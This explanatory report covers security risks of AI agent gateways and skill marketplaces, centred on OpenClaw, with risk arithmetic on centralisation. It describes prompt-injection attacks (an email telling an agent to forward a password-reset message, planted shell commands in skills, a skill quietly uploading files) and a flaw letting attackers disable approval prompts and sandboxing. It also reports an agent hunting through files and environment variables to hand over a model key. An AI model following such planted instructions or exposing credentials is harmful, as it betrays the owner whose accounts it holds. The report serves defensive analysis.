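# Risks of centralised gateways and skill marketplaces for AI agents

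## AI agents, skills, gateways and marketplaces

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a web browser or an email account. Many agents reach their users, models and tools through gateways, which are services they share with other agents. Owners extend their agents with skills, add-ons that third parties publish on public marketplaces. Sharing makes agents cheaper to run and easier to extend, but it also allows one mistake or one attacker to affect many agents at once. In 2025 and 2026, attackers breached gateways and published malicious skills.

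The shared services come in three kinds. An agent gateway is the long-running program that connects an agent to its chat channels, tools and stored credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act as a user or a service). A model gateway is a proxy that forwards requests from many applications or agents to model providers and holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM is an open-source example. A model gateway that a third party runs for others is called a router. A tool host runs tool servers for many customers' agents and often stores the customers' credentials for the services those tools connect to. An agent may depend on all three or only on an agent gateway.

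### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users host themselves, on a laptop or a rented server. It was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was briefly called Moltbot in early 2026 before it became OpenClaw. The old names appear in documents from those months. OpenClaw's *ClawdHub* (2026) is a January guide to the marketplace now called ClawHub, and Auth0, a company that sells login software, wrote its security advice for "Moltbot".

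The project grew very fast. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that changes to its code rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. Chinese companies have built versions for people who would rather not set it up themselves. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of a desktop edition from Zhipu AI, an assistant from Tencent that takes commands through WeChat, and cloud versions from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Volcano Engine. With a cloud version, the gateway no longer runs on the user's machine.

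Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, divide OpenClaw into five parts: the gateway; a runtime that assembles the model's input and acts on its output; the tools; the skills; and the stored sessions that carry information from one conversation to the next. Each host machine has one gateway, which, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, controls every chat connection, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage. Phones and other computers can pair with the gateway and give the agent access to their cameras, screen recordings or location. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a similar process that links another agent, Hermes, to more than 20 messaging platforms.

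### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected OpenClaw to Telegram and a mailbox, and has routed its requests to the model provider through a model gateway. The user types "summarise my unread mail".

The message goes first to Telegram, whose servers can read it because Telegram does not encrypt chats with bots end to end. The agent gateway then collects the message with a bot token, a credential that lets its holder read what people write to the bot and reply as the bot. WhatsApp encrypts its chats end to end, but the agent gateway is one of the two ends, so it still receives plain text.

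The agent gateway then checks whether the sender may use the agent and places the message in a session, a stored conversation with its own history. Next, the runtime builds a prompt from base instructions, a short list of skills, some context files and any settings for this run, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. The tokens for every chat channel, the gateway's own login token and the key for the model gateway are all held together at this point. There may also be keys for particular skills, which OpenClaw's *Skills* describes as going into the host process for the length of the run. All the text is readable here too. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment) can by default read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users'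 transcripts.

The prompt now travels over an encrypted connection to the model gateway, which must decrypt the request to forward it. The gateway checks the agent's key, replaces it with the provider's real key, may log the prompt and its cost, and passes the request on. Whoever runs the gateway can therefore read every prompt from every connected agent, including any password pasted into a conversation. The model provider receives the same text and its own key, but no credential for the mailbox.

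The model can only return text, in this case a structured request to use a tool. If the user has installed a skill for handling mail, the model's first request will probably be for that skill's instructions, and its next for the unread messages. Each request passes back through the model gateway, which could alter it, to the agent gateway, which carries it out. The mailbox token stays on the user's machine if the mail tool runs there, but if the tool runs at a tool host, the host keeps the token, fetches the messages and can read them.

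The messages are then added to the model's input, which goes through the model gateway to the provider again. The model writes the summary, and the agent gateway posts it to Telegram and saves it in the session. The tool host, the operator of the model gateway and the model provider have now each handled the full text of the mail.

Some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of an email as one sequence of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material the model should only summarise. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, trace the problem to this mixture of system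 instructions and untrusted input. The most important kind for agents is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the agent but plants the text in a web page, a document or an email. For instance, an attacker could send an email telling the agent to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent sends the message from the user's own account, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the mailbox password.

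Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, ran 200 ClawHub skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the content that the agent processed. The agent executed the planted command with 48.5% of the skills. For example, a travel skill might tell the agent to put a city's name into a shell command. If the agent copies the name from an attacker's web page, the shell runs any commands hidden in it. The researchers had picked skills that their tools had flagged for coding flaws, so the figure is not an estimate for skills in general. But in almost all the cases where the planted command ran, the agent's own shell executed it before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0% of the 200 skills. This suggests that most of the weakness lies in how agents build and run commands.

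### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic developed the skill format. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) records that the company made the format an open standard in December 2025. A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

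The standard's website, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, opening further files or running scripts as needed. Loading in stages is meant to save space in the model's input. In OpenClaw, the initial list takes 195 characters plus, for each skill, 97 characters and the length of its name, description and file location. If those three items total 200 characters per skill, a list of twenty skills takes a little over 6,000 characters, however long their full instructions are.

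An agent picks skills by their descriptions, so a description that misstates what the code does will mislead the agent as well as the user. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch between description and code as a main weakness of open marketplaces. The agent can also run a script without reading it. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF forms uses a Python script to extract the form fields without loading the script or the PDF into the model's input. This is efficient, but it means that code can run which neither the user nor the model has read.

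A skill has no account or permissions of its own. Its scripts run as part of the agent's process, which runs as the user, and its written instructions take effect when the model follows them with the tools it already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill gives it authority to direct the agent but adds no privilege that the agent lacked. The skill can therefore open any folder or empty any mailbox that the agent can, but no others. In OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted user, commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt.

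The format has a field where authors can list tools they want approved in advance. Although the field looks like a set of permissions, Pandey and colleagues note that in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Of the 6,061 marketplace listings whose opening fields the researchers could parse, only 770 declared any tools.

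Skills resemble some older kinds of add-on. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, compared them in a table, from which these rows come:

| Add-on | Access of its code | Vetting | Autonomy | What an attack can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Sandbox | Moderate | None | Web pages, network |
| Code package (npm) | Full | Minimal | None | The software build |
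| MCP server | Full | Minimal | Varies | Files, network, model |
| Agent skill | Full | Minimal | High | Files, network, model |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a running program that offers an agent defined operations, such as searching a mailbox, and returns the results. A skill is a set of files that the agent reads, and it may well explain how to use an MCP server's tools. The reach of "full" access also depends on which machine runs the code. An MCP server at a tool host can reach the host's files, while a skill's script usually runs where the user's own files are. A developer writes and reviews the calls to a code package, whereas the agent decides when to use a skill and with what input. The vetting column describes late 2025, and some marketplaces have since added automatic scanners.

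### The marketplaces and their size

A marketplace is a public registry where third parties publish skills and users or agents install them. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, and skills.sh and SkillsMP are two others. A skill's publisher is the account that offers it. Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent will look for it.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) made the newest count of ClawHub, collecting 85,130 skills for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, published in November. Xiong and Zhang had found 33,399 on 20 March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Other counts fit this series badly. Li and colleagues took 48,682 skills from the registry's public mirror in March, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used a snapshot of 66,157 from 20 April, more than Xiong and Zhang found two months later. The counts probably differ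 partly because of timing, since publishers were adding about 850 listings a day in March, and partly because removals make later crawls smaller, but all are in the tens of thousands.

SkillsMP gathers skill files from public code repositories, so its size is harder to interpret. Crawls that Pandey and colleagues cite found 15,082 skills there in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, and Yang and colleagues now put its index at more than four million skill files. Its size is a better measure of how common the format has become than of how many skills people use.

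Downloads on ClawHub are spread unevenly across skills. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads by 22 June. The median skill had 515, while the top 1%, about 650 skills, had 21% of the total and the top 10% had 47%. Downloads are a better measure of attention than of active use, but an attacker who took over one of those 650 skills would reach far more agents than one who published a new skill. More than half of the skills that Li and colleagues collected contained only written instructions and no executable code.

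### Why people centralise

The main benefits of a model gateway are administrative. Without one, a company with fifty agents and three model providers could have 150 copies of keys in configuration files, and if a key leaked, it would have to find every copy. With a gateway, the company stores three provider keys and gives each agent its own key, which it can cancel separately. It can also cap spending, keep logs and block a model for all agents from one place. An agent gateway similarly lets its owner control in one place who may message the agent and which tools it may use. A tool host runs the server for each outside service and handles the login, so its customers don't have to.

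Marketplaces instead help users find add-ons. ClawHub shows each skill's version history, download count and scan results, which tell a user more than a folder linked in a chat would. A publisher can write a skill once for every agent that supports the standard. A marketplace's staff can remove a bad skill for all future users in one step, though copies already on people's machines remain.

### Supply-chain attacks

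A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The attacker might tamper with an update to a popular package or take over an honest publisher's account. The victims then install the harmful version themselves, through a channel their defences allow, and the attacker needs only one successful compromise to reach them all. Gateways are also exposed, because they are software with updates and dependencies. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub as a critical link in the software supply chain for agents.

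Skills can be attacked in a way that ordinary packages can't, because a skill's text is input to the model. An attacker can hide harmful code in a script, as with any package, or write harmful instructions into SKILL.md. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets and whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The agent uploads the file with the user's permissions because the task's instructions include that step. The attack requires neither a malicious program in the skill's folder nor a flaw in the user's software.

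## What a single point of exposure is, and how sharing changes the risk

The spreadsheet skill harms only the people who install it, but an attacker who breaks into a gateway can reach every agent behind it, including agents whose owners never installed a skill. Writers often use "single point of failure" for both breakdowns and break-ins, which need different names because they have different remedies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies the phrase to the dependence of critical functions on a few cloud and model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report for insurers, applies it both to cloud outages and to a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

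### Four kinds of dependence

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. If a company's only model gateway crashes, its agents can't reach a model until the gateway restarts, but nobody has stolen anything.

A single point of exposure is a component whose compromise gives an attacker the data or powers of everything that depends on it. A model gateway is usually a single point of failure too, but some components are only one or the other. A relay that forwards encrypted messages it cannot read will stop all traffic if it breaks, but an attacker who compromises it would learn little. Agents can run without a backup store that holds copies of all their credentials, but an attacker who copies the store can act as any of them.

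A shared flaw is a weakness present in many separately run copies of the same software. An attacker still has to attack each copy, but the same method works on all of them.

A marketplace such as ClawHub supplies skills to many agents. A malicious skill reaches only the agents that install it, so a popular one reaches more. The marketplace becomes a single point of exposure when someone who controls it can replace the skills that agents install or update. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of capture as a risk wherever agents fill and modify the registries and marketplaces they use.

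The blast radius of a compromise is the set of agents, accounts and data it can reach. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee count everything within reach during an attack, including permissions that normally go unused. If an agent only ever reads a calendar, but its token also lets it delete files, the files are within the blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius. They warn against multiplying three separate averages, because one attack can raise all three quantities at once. In their simulation, which uses invented parameters, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

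### Some hard cases

Suppose 40,000 people each run their own copy of one agent program. If all the copies update themselves automatically from one server, that server is a single point of exposure, because whoever controls it can send code to all 40,000 machines. An individual machine is not one, because breaking into it gives an attacker only one owner's accounts. The copies may well share a flaw, though, and how much damage it does depends on how many copies a stranger can reach, which is why exposed OpenClaw installations matter.

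Suppose a company has two gateways that hold the same master key. Each has a 1% chance of being down at a given moment and a 1% chance of being broken into during a year, and all these events are independent. Both gateways are down together only 0.01% of the time, so a full outage is a hundred times rarer than with one gateway. But a break-in at either one exposes the master key, and the chance of that during a year is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. The second gateway removes a single point of failure but nearly doubles the risk of total compromise. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that, against an attacker who can strike several targets at once, dividing a system without dividing its credentials is "close to no segmentation at all". A tool host with thousands of separate servers can have the same problem if one credential opens them all, as the flaw at Smithery showed.

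Separate gateways with separate keys may still share a weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a single adversarial prompt can affect every agent built on the same base model. Separating the gateways does not remove that flaw, because it is in the model.

### The same average loss, spread differently

In an example with illustrative figures, a company has 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. The expected loss is 10 agents a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far years typically stray from the average, is about 3. Losing more than 20 agents would happen less than once in 500 years.

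The company then puts all 1,000 agents behind one gateway, which also has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. The expected loss is still 1% of 1,000, or 10 agents, but the company now loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 agents in the remaining year. The standard deviation rises to about 99.5 agents.

With ten gateways of 100 agents each, the chance that at least one suffers a breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each breach compromises 100 agents, so the expected loss is again 10 agents, with a standard deviation of about 31.5. In general, for N agents in g equal groups, each with a probability p of compromise, the standard deviation is N × √(p(1 − p)/g). Having a hundred times as many groups therefore reduces the standard deviation by a factor of ten without changing the expected loss.

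Whether the spread matters depends on how the harm grows with the size of a loss. If the company can rebuild 20 agents a week, replacing ten compromised agents would take a few days, but replacing 1,000 would take 50 weeks, and most of the business might stop during that time. For such a company, one loss of 1,000 is far worse than a hundred losses of ten. A company that could restore everything from a clean copy in an hour might prefer a single gateway, with one large loss and 99 years without any.

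### A flaw common to every copy

The example so far assumes that the ten gateways fail independently. Real gateways often run the same software, which exposes them to what safety engineers call common-cause failure. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat define this as a single event that affects several components, and it can defeat the purpose of having spares. In its guidance, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells analysts to look for groups of components with similarities such as the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Ten gateways from one vendor, configured by one team from one template, would easily qualify as such a group.

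The beta-factor model is the usual way to quantify this. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that a component in this model fails either alone or together with its whole group. If the example also includes a 0.1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in every copy before anyone can patch it, each gateway's total risk rises to about 1.1%, and beta is about 9%.

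| Arrangement of 1,000 agents | Chance of some loss in a year | Usual size of a loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing all | Chance of losing all, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Over 99.9% | About 10 | 3.1 | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Ten gateways | 9.6% | 100 | 31.5 | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| One gateway | 1% | 1,000 | 99.5 | 1% | 1.1% |

Only the last column includes the shared flaw. Splitting one gateway into ten cuts the chance of total loss from 1.1% to 0.1%, and further splitting can't reduce it. Even with 1,000 separate agents, the shared flaw raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 31, as if the company had bundled them into ten gateways.

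Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst years, say the worst 1%. In this example, that average approaches 10 agents per 1,000 in a very large fleet without a shared flaw. With the flaw, one in ten of the worst years is a total loss, so the average can't fall below about 109 per 1,000, however large the fleet is. In their simulation, the reserve needed to cover 99% of outcomes was $153 per agent for 256 independent agents and $782 for 256 that shared a base model.

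The beta-factor model overstates the damage from a shared flaw, because a real flaw seldom reaches every copy. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and patches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that AI developers patch quickly and that most application developers keep a second model provider ready, though a second provider helps more with outages than with theft. If a shared flaw reached only a tenth of the copies, the company in the example would lose 100 agents, the same number as in a breach of one of ten gateways.

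### The monoculture debate

One response to a shared flaw is to run different software on different machines. Security experts argued about this for years after *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of consumer client software sales in the United States. The paper argued that worms such as Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities, so a worm could find its next target with few guesses. Spare machines protect against random faults but don't help if an attack can reach them all. *CyberInsecurity* called on governments to limit any operating system to 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government itself. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned of software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but described the paper's conclusions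 as independent.

This argument applies most directly to the 40,000 separate copies. Geer and colleagues worried mainly about the mass of ordinary desktops whose owners could not defend them. They were much less worried about unique, valuable targets, which a society can identify and assign trained people to protect. A shared gateway with a professional staff is closer to the kind of target they thought defensible, so anyone who cites the report against such a gateway has to address this difference.

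Critics doubted that diversity was available or worthwhile. The network engineer Scott Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten vendors who shared no code, one flaw would put only about 10% of it at risk, but he thought it next to impossible to find more than three such vendors. The analyst firm RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that staff with two systems have two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report warning against monoculture, later agreed that diversity reduces expertise and that two systems are little better than one.

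Different programs may also fail together. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) reports experiments in which independently written versions of a program did not fail independently, although there was some improvement. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations of whole networks that diversity did not necessarily improve security, because the effect depended heavily on how vulnerable each alternative was. Replacing half of a sound system with a more vulnerable one can make the network less secure.

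The most useful contribution came from a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to install almost identical software on all its desktops. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports its findings, which depend on the type of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, since experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it.
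- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because one error is present everywhere.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to get into others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest machine as a way in.

The example above shows how trust attacks work. Ten different gateways that accept each other's commands have a 9.6% chance that at least one will be breached, and any breach can spread to all 1,000 agents. A single gateway would have a 1% chance of the same loss.

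The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add automatic diversity, in which the system randomises details such as where a program sits in memory. An attack written for one layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls the combination "a very sensible defense". It transfers only partly to agents, because prompt injection depends on what a text means and a stolen key works whatever the memory layout. Geer returned to the question in ACM Queue and saw advantages both in having all computers alike and in having them all different.

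### When an attack pays

Attackers choose their targets, but the calculations so far have assumed the same 1% chance of a break-in for small and large gateways. An attack is profitable when its chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents it reaches and the value of each agent to the attacker, exceeds its cost.

Suppose an attack costs $20,000, has a 50% chance of success and yields $50 per agent from stolen keys and data. The expected return is $25 per agent, so the attack is profitable only if the gateway serves more than 800 agents. Attacking a gateway with 1,000 agents would yield an expected profit of $5,000. Attacking one with 100 agents would return only $2,500 on average, so an attacker seeking profit would have no reason to try. Splitting a large gateway into smaller ones can therefore reduce the probability of an attack as well as the number of agents it affects.

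A shared flaw removes much of this protection. If the $20,000 buys a method that works on all ten gateways, and each further attack costs almost nothing, the attacker can again reach 1,000 agents and make the same $5,000 profit. Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to reduce the cost of finding targets and attacking many at once. If the cost of an attack fell to $2,000, the break-even point would drop to 80 agents, and each small gateway would be worth attacking separately.

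Nagaraj and Lee's own calculation also includes the attacker's other options and the expected cost of getting caught. An attacker who could make $5,000 elsewhere with the same effort would need 1,000 agents rather than 800 before attacking the gateway became the better choice. Better defences also raise the threshold. If they halve the attacker's chance of success, it doubles from 800 to 1,600.

### The argument against centralisation

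Moving agents behind a shared component raises both the expected loss and the worst possible loss if three premises hold: the component has power over everything behind it, attackers prefer targets with more behind them, and the component's defenders do not get better in proportion.

Many shared gateways have power over everything behind them because of how they are designed. A model gateway needs no mailbox password, and a tool host can keep each customer's credentials under a separate key. But a gateway's power can also be indirect. Someone who controls a model gateway can alter the model's requests to use tools, and the agent may then send mail on the attacker's behalf with credentials the gateway never held. An agent that asks its user before sending anything would limit the damage. So it is roughly right that a gateway has power over everything behind it when it handles readable text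 and serves agents with broad permissions. An owner can reduce that power by narrowing those permissions.

The older literature gives good support to the claim that attackers prefer large targets. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra malware that common products suffer, partly because they attract attackers and partly because infections spread faster among them. The best objection is that large targets also tend to have better defences and draw more attention from the police, so a thief may do better with small ones. Nagaraj and Lee accept this for attackers who want money. They answer that some attackers, such as states that want to cause disruption, care little about cost, and that these attackers cause the worst losses. If so, a record full of ordinary theft would be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. They seem right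 about the extreme cases, but they concede that for most attacks the preference for large targets depends on what the attack costs.

The premise about defenders is the weakest. A company that runs one gateway for thousands of customers can employ full-time staff to watch it around the clock and patch it within hours, which few of those customers could do themselves. Bruce Schneier judged that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. The Air Force workshop reached a similar view about configuration, although its participants had no data on how common configuration attacks were. Dominant suppliers can also improve. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observed that much of the 2003 argument had rested on Microsoft's culture of insecurity, and that the company had since come to take security seriously.

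Suppose a specialist cuts the probability of a breach from 1% to 0.1% a year. This tenfold reduction is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. The expected loss falls from 10 agents a year to one. The standard deviation is about 32 agents, almost the same as with ten ordinary gateways, which would still lose 10 agents a year on average. If those ten gateways have the 0.1% shared flaw, their chance of total loss is no lower than the specialist's. On these numbers, the company should centralise.

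If the larger prize draws ten times as many attacks, a tenfold better defence only brings the risk back to 1%, and the expected loss to 10. To lower the risk further, the specialist has to improve its defence by more than the attacks increase. Some operators may not do so, because their customers bear much of the loss from a breach. Nagaraj and Lee show that firms spend too little on prevention when a breach at one endangers others, and an operator that doesn't pay for its customers' losses has a similar incentive to underspend.

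If the premise about defenders is false, sharing does not necessarily raise the expected loss. One successful breach can still compromise every agent, because making a breach less likely does not reduce the number of agents exposed to it. For a company that could not survive losing all its agents at once, that may be reason enough to divide them, which it could do while keeping the specialist. If the specialist ran ten separate gateways of 100 agents each, with separate credentials and a 0.1% annual risk of breach per gateway, the expected loss would still be one agent a year, and there would be about a 1% chance each year of losing 100. Losing all the agents would then require a shared flaw or a way into all ten gateways, most likely through an administrator's account at the specialist.

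## Gateways that run the agent: exposed and vulnerable OpenClaw installations

A break-in at one OpenClaw gateway normally exposes only its owner's accounts. But in early 2026, researchers found a series of flaws in the program, and internet scans found tens of thousands of installations that strangers could connect to.

### What an attacker gains

Whoever controls an agent gateway can do almost anything its agent can do, including reading the owner's chats and sending messages in the owner's name. OpenClaw's *Security* (version of 25 January 2026) warns that the gateway's folder may hold transcripts of past sessions as well as credentials, so an attacker may also find passwords that people pasted into a conversation. If the agent uses a browser that is already logged in to the owner's other accounts, the attacker can use those accounts too. The gateway may also be able to run commands on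 a Mac that the owner has paired with it.

An attacker doesn't need to know where the credentials are, because the agent can look for them. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes a test that the security-ratings company Bitsight ran on its own installation. The testers first asked the agent for the configuration file, which did not contain the key for the model provider. They then asked for the key itself, and the agent searched files and environment variables until it found the key.

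The attacker can also rewrite the tool policies, which set which tools the agent may use and when it must ask for approval. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* adds that such abuse can be hard to notice because the agent's actions may look legitimate.

### CVE-2026-25253

The best-documented flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by a researcher at the security company depthfirst, explains how one visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the visitor's computer.

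An owner manages the gateway through a control page, which keeps the gateway's login token in the browser. The page could take a gateway's address from the link that opened it. It then saved the address, connected to it without the owner's confirmation, and sent the token as part of the connection. These steps were harmless individually, but together they let an attacker steal the token if the owner opened a link that gave the attacker's server as the gateway's address.

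If the gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could now log in with the stolen token. Most gateways listened only on loopback, an internal address that only programs on the same machine can reach, but the attacker could reach these through the owner's browser. While the owner had the attacker's page open, a script on that page could connect to the local gateway. Browsers normally restrict what a script from one site can do with another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw uses. The receiving program has to check which site a WebSocket request came from, and OpenClaw's gateway did not.

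The token gave the attacker an administrator's powers. The attacker could use it to turn off two protections that OpenClaw had designed to limit what a misled agent could do: the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands, and the sandbox that keeps commands from running directly on the machine. The attacker could then run any command. All this took milliseconds, and the owner did not have to type or approve anything.

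OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January. The control page now asks for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address, so attackers can no longer use a link to take the token silently. The update did not cancel tokens that attackers already had, and depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace theirs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a later finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious page could still take over a local agent during ordinary browsing.

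### Outside visitors who looked local

Another fault affected people who set up a reverse proxy so they could use their agent from elsewhere. This program receives requests from the internet and passes them to a service on the same machine. According to OpenClaw's January document, the gateway required a login only if the owner had set one, and otherwise accepted any connection from its own machine. Requests forwarded by the proxy appeared to come from that machine, so a stranger could get the access meant for someone using it directly.

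By 25 January, OpenClaw's setup wizard was creating a token by default, even for local use. The people most at risk were probably those who had installed the program earlier, skipped the wizard or removed the token.

ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial record, describes the fix. The owner lists the addresses of any proxies, and the gateway then reads a header that the proxy adds to the request to find where each visitor really came from. This helped only owners who knew to make the list, but two later changes helped the others. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option of running without a login, according to release notes that Cruz quotes. OpenClaw's current *Network exposure* document says the gateway now rejects requests from a local proxy that the owner hasn't listed.

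There was another problem with the header, because a visitor may be able to write part of it. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), an advisory from 26 March, describes how visitors could forge entries to look local even when the owner had listed the proxy correctly.

### How many gateways strangers could reach

Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw gateways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a search by the title of the control page. According to ClawDocs, SecurityScorecard identified the pages by their icons, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the total from that scan. An article on the website of the antivirus company Bitdefender, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026), gives a higher figure but also credits it to SecurityScorecard.

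In late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview, which Claw Times summarises. About a week later, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported the result of another Censys search. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes the public list that gives the largest total.

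| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages with either of the two older titles | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct installations seen in daily scans of the default port | Over 30,000 |
| 2 February | SecurityScorecard, in ClawDocs | Control pages with a known icon | 40,214 |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Gateways found with expanded detection | Over 135,000 |
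| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | Results of a live Censys search, query not given | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Recently scanned services that Censys identified as OpenClaw | 63,070 |
| By June | fanweixiao | Entries on a public list, method not given | 605,904 |

The February figures are an unreliable measure of growth. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed copies already using the new name. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 gateways, but these shared 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been lower. The rise to 135,000 probably came largely from better detection, since Constantinescu notes that lower counts had appeared on the same day.

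The two March figures are even harder to reconcile, because both came from Censys. An eightfold fall in a week is unlikely, so most of the difference must come from how the searches were run. CyberDesserts published its query, which covered four ports and required a scan within roughly the previous day. That makes 63,070 the better estimate of live gateways, though it omits those on other ports. CyberDesserts also concludes that exposure had fallen by 53% since February. Some of that fall may be real, but the calculation compares one company's count with another's.

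The public list is the newest source and one of the weakest. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, from AI Insight Log, reported 250,586 entries, and the list had 605,904 by June. Each entry records whether the gateway requires a login, so the total includes protected gateways. The growth might reflect more installations, better searching or old entries that nobody removed.

A reachable gateway responds to requests from strangers, but that doesn't mean a stranger can take it over. Censys found that most of the gateways it saw still required a token. ClawDocs, however, cites the software company JFrog for a claim that 93.4% of reachable gateways had critical login bypasses, but gives no method. Requiring a token may also offer little protection, since Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as one.

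SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the gateways it observed as vulnerable to attacks that run code on the machine, and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted more than 17,500 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253. Exposure is a poor measure of risk for that flaw, because an attacker had to lure the owner of an old gateway to a web page whether or not a scan could see the gateway. The counts matter more for missing logins, weak tokens and the reverse-proxy fault, which a stranger can exploit without the owner's help. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy gateway, who saw the first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the agent and tried to get past the gateway's login.

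### Whether the default setting was to blame

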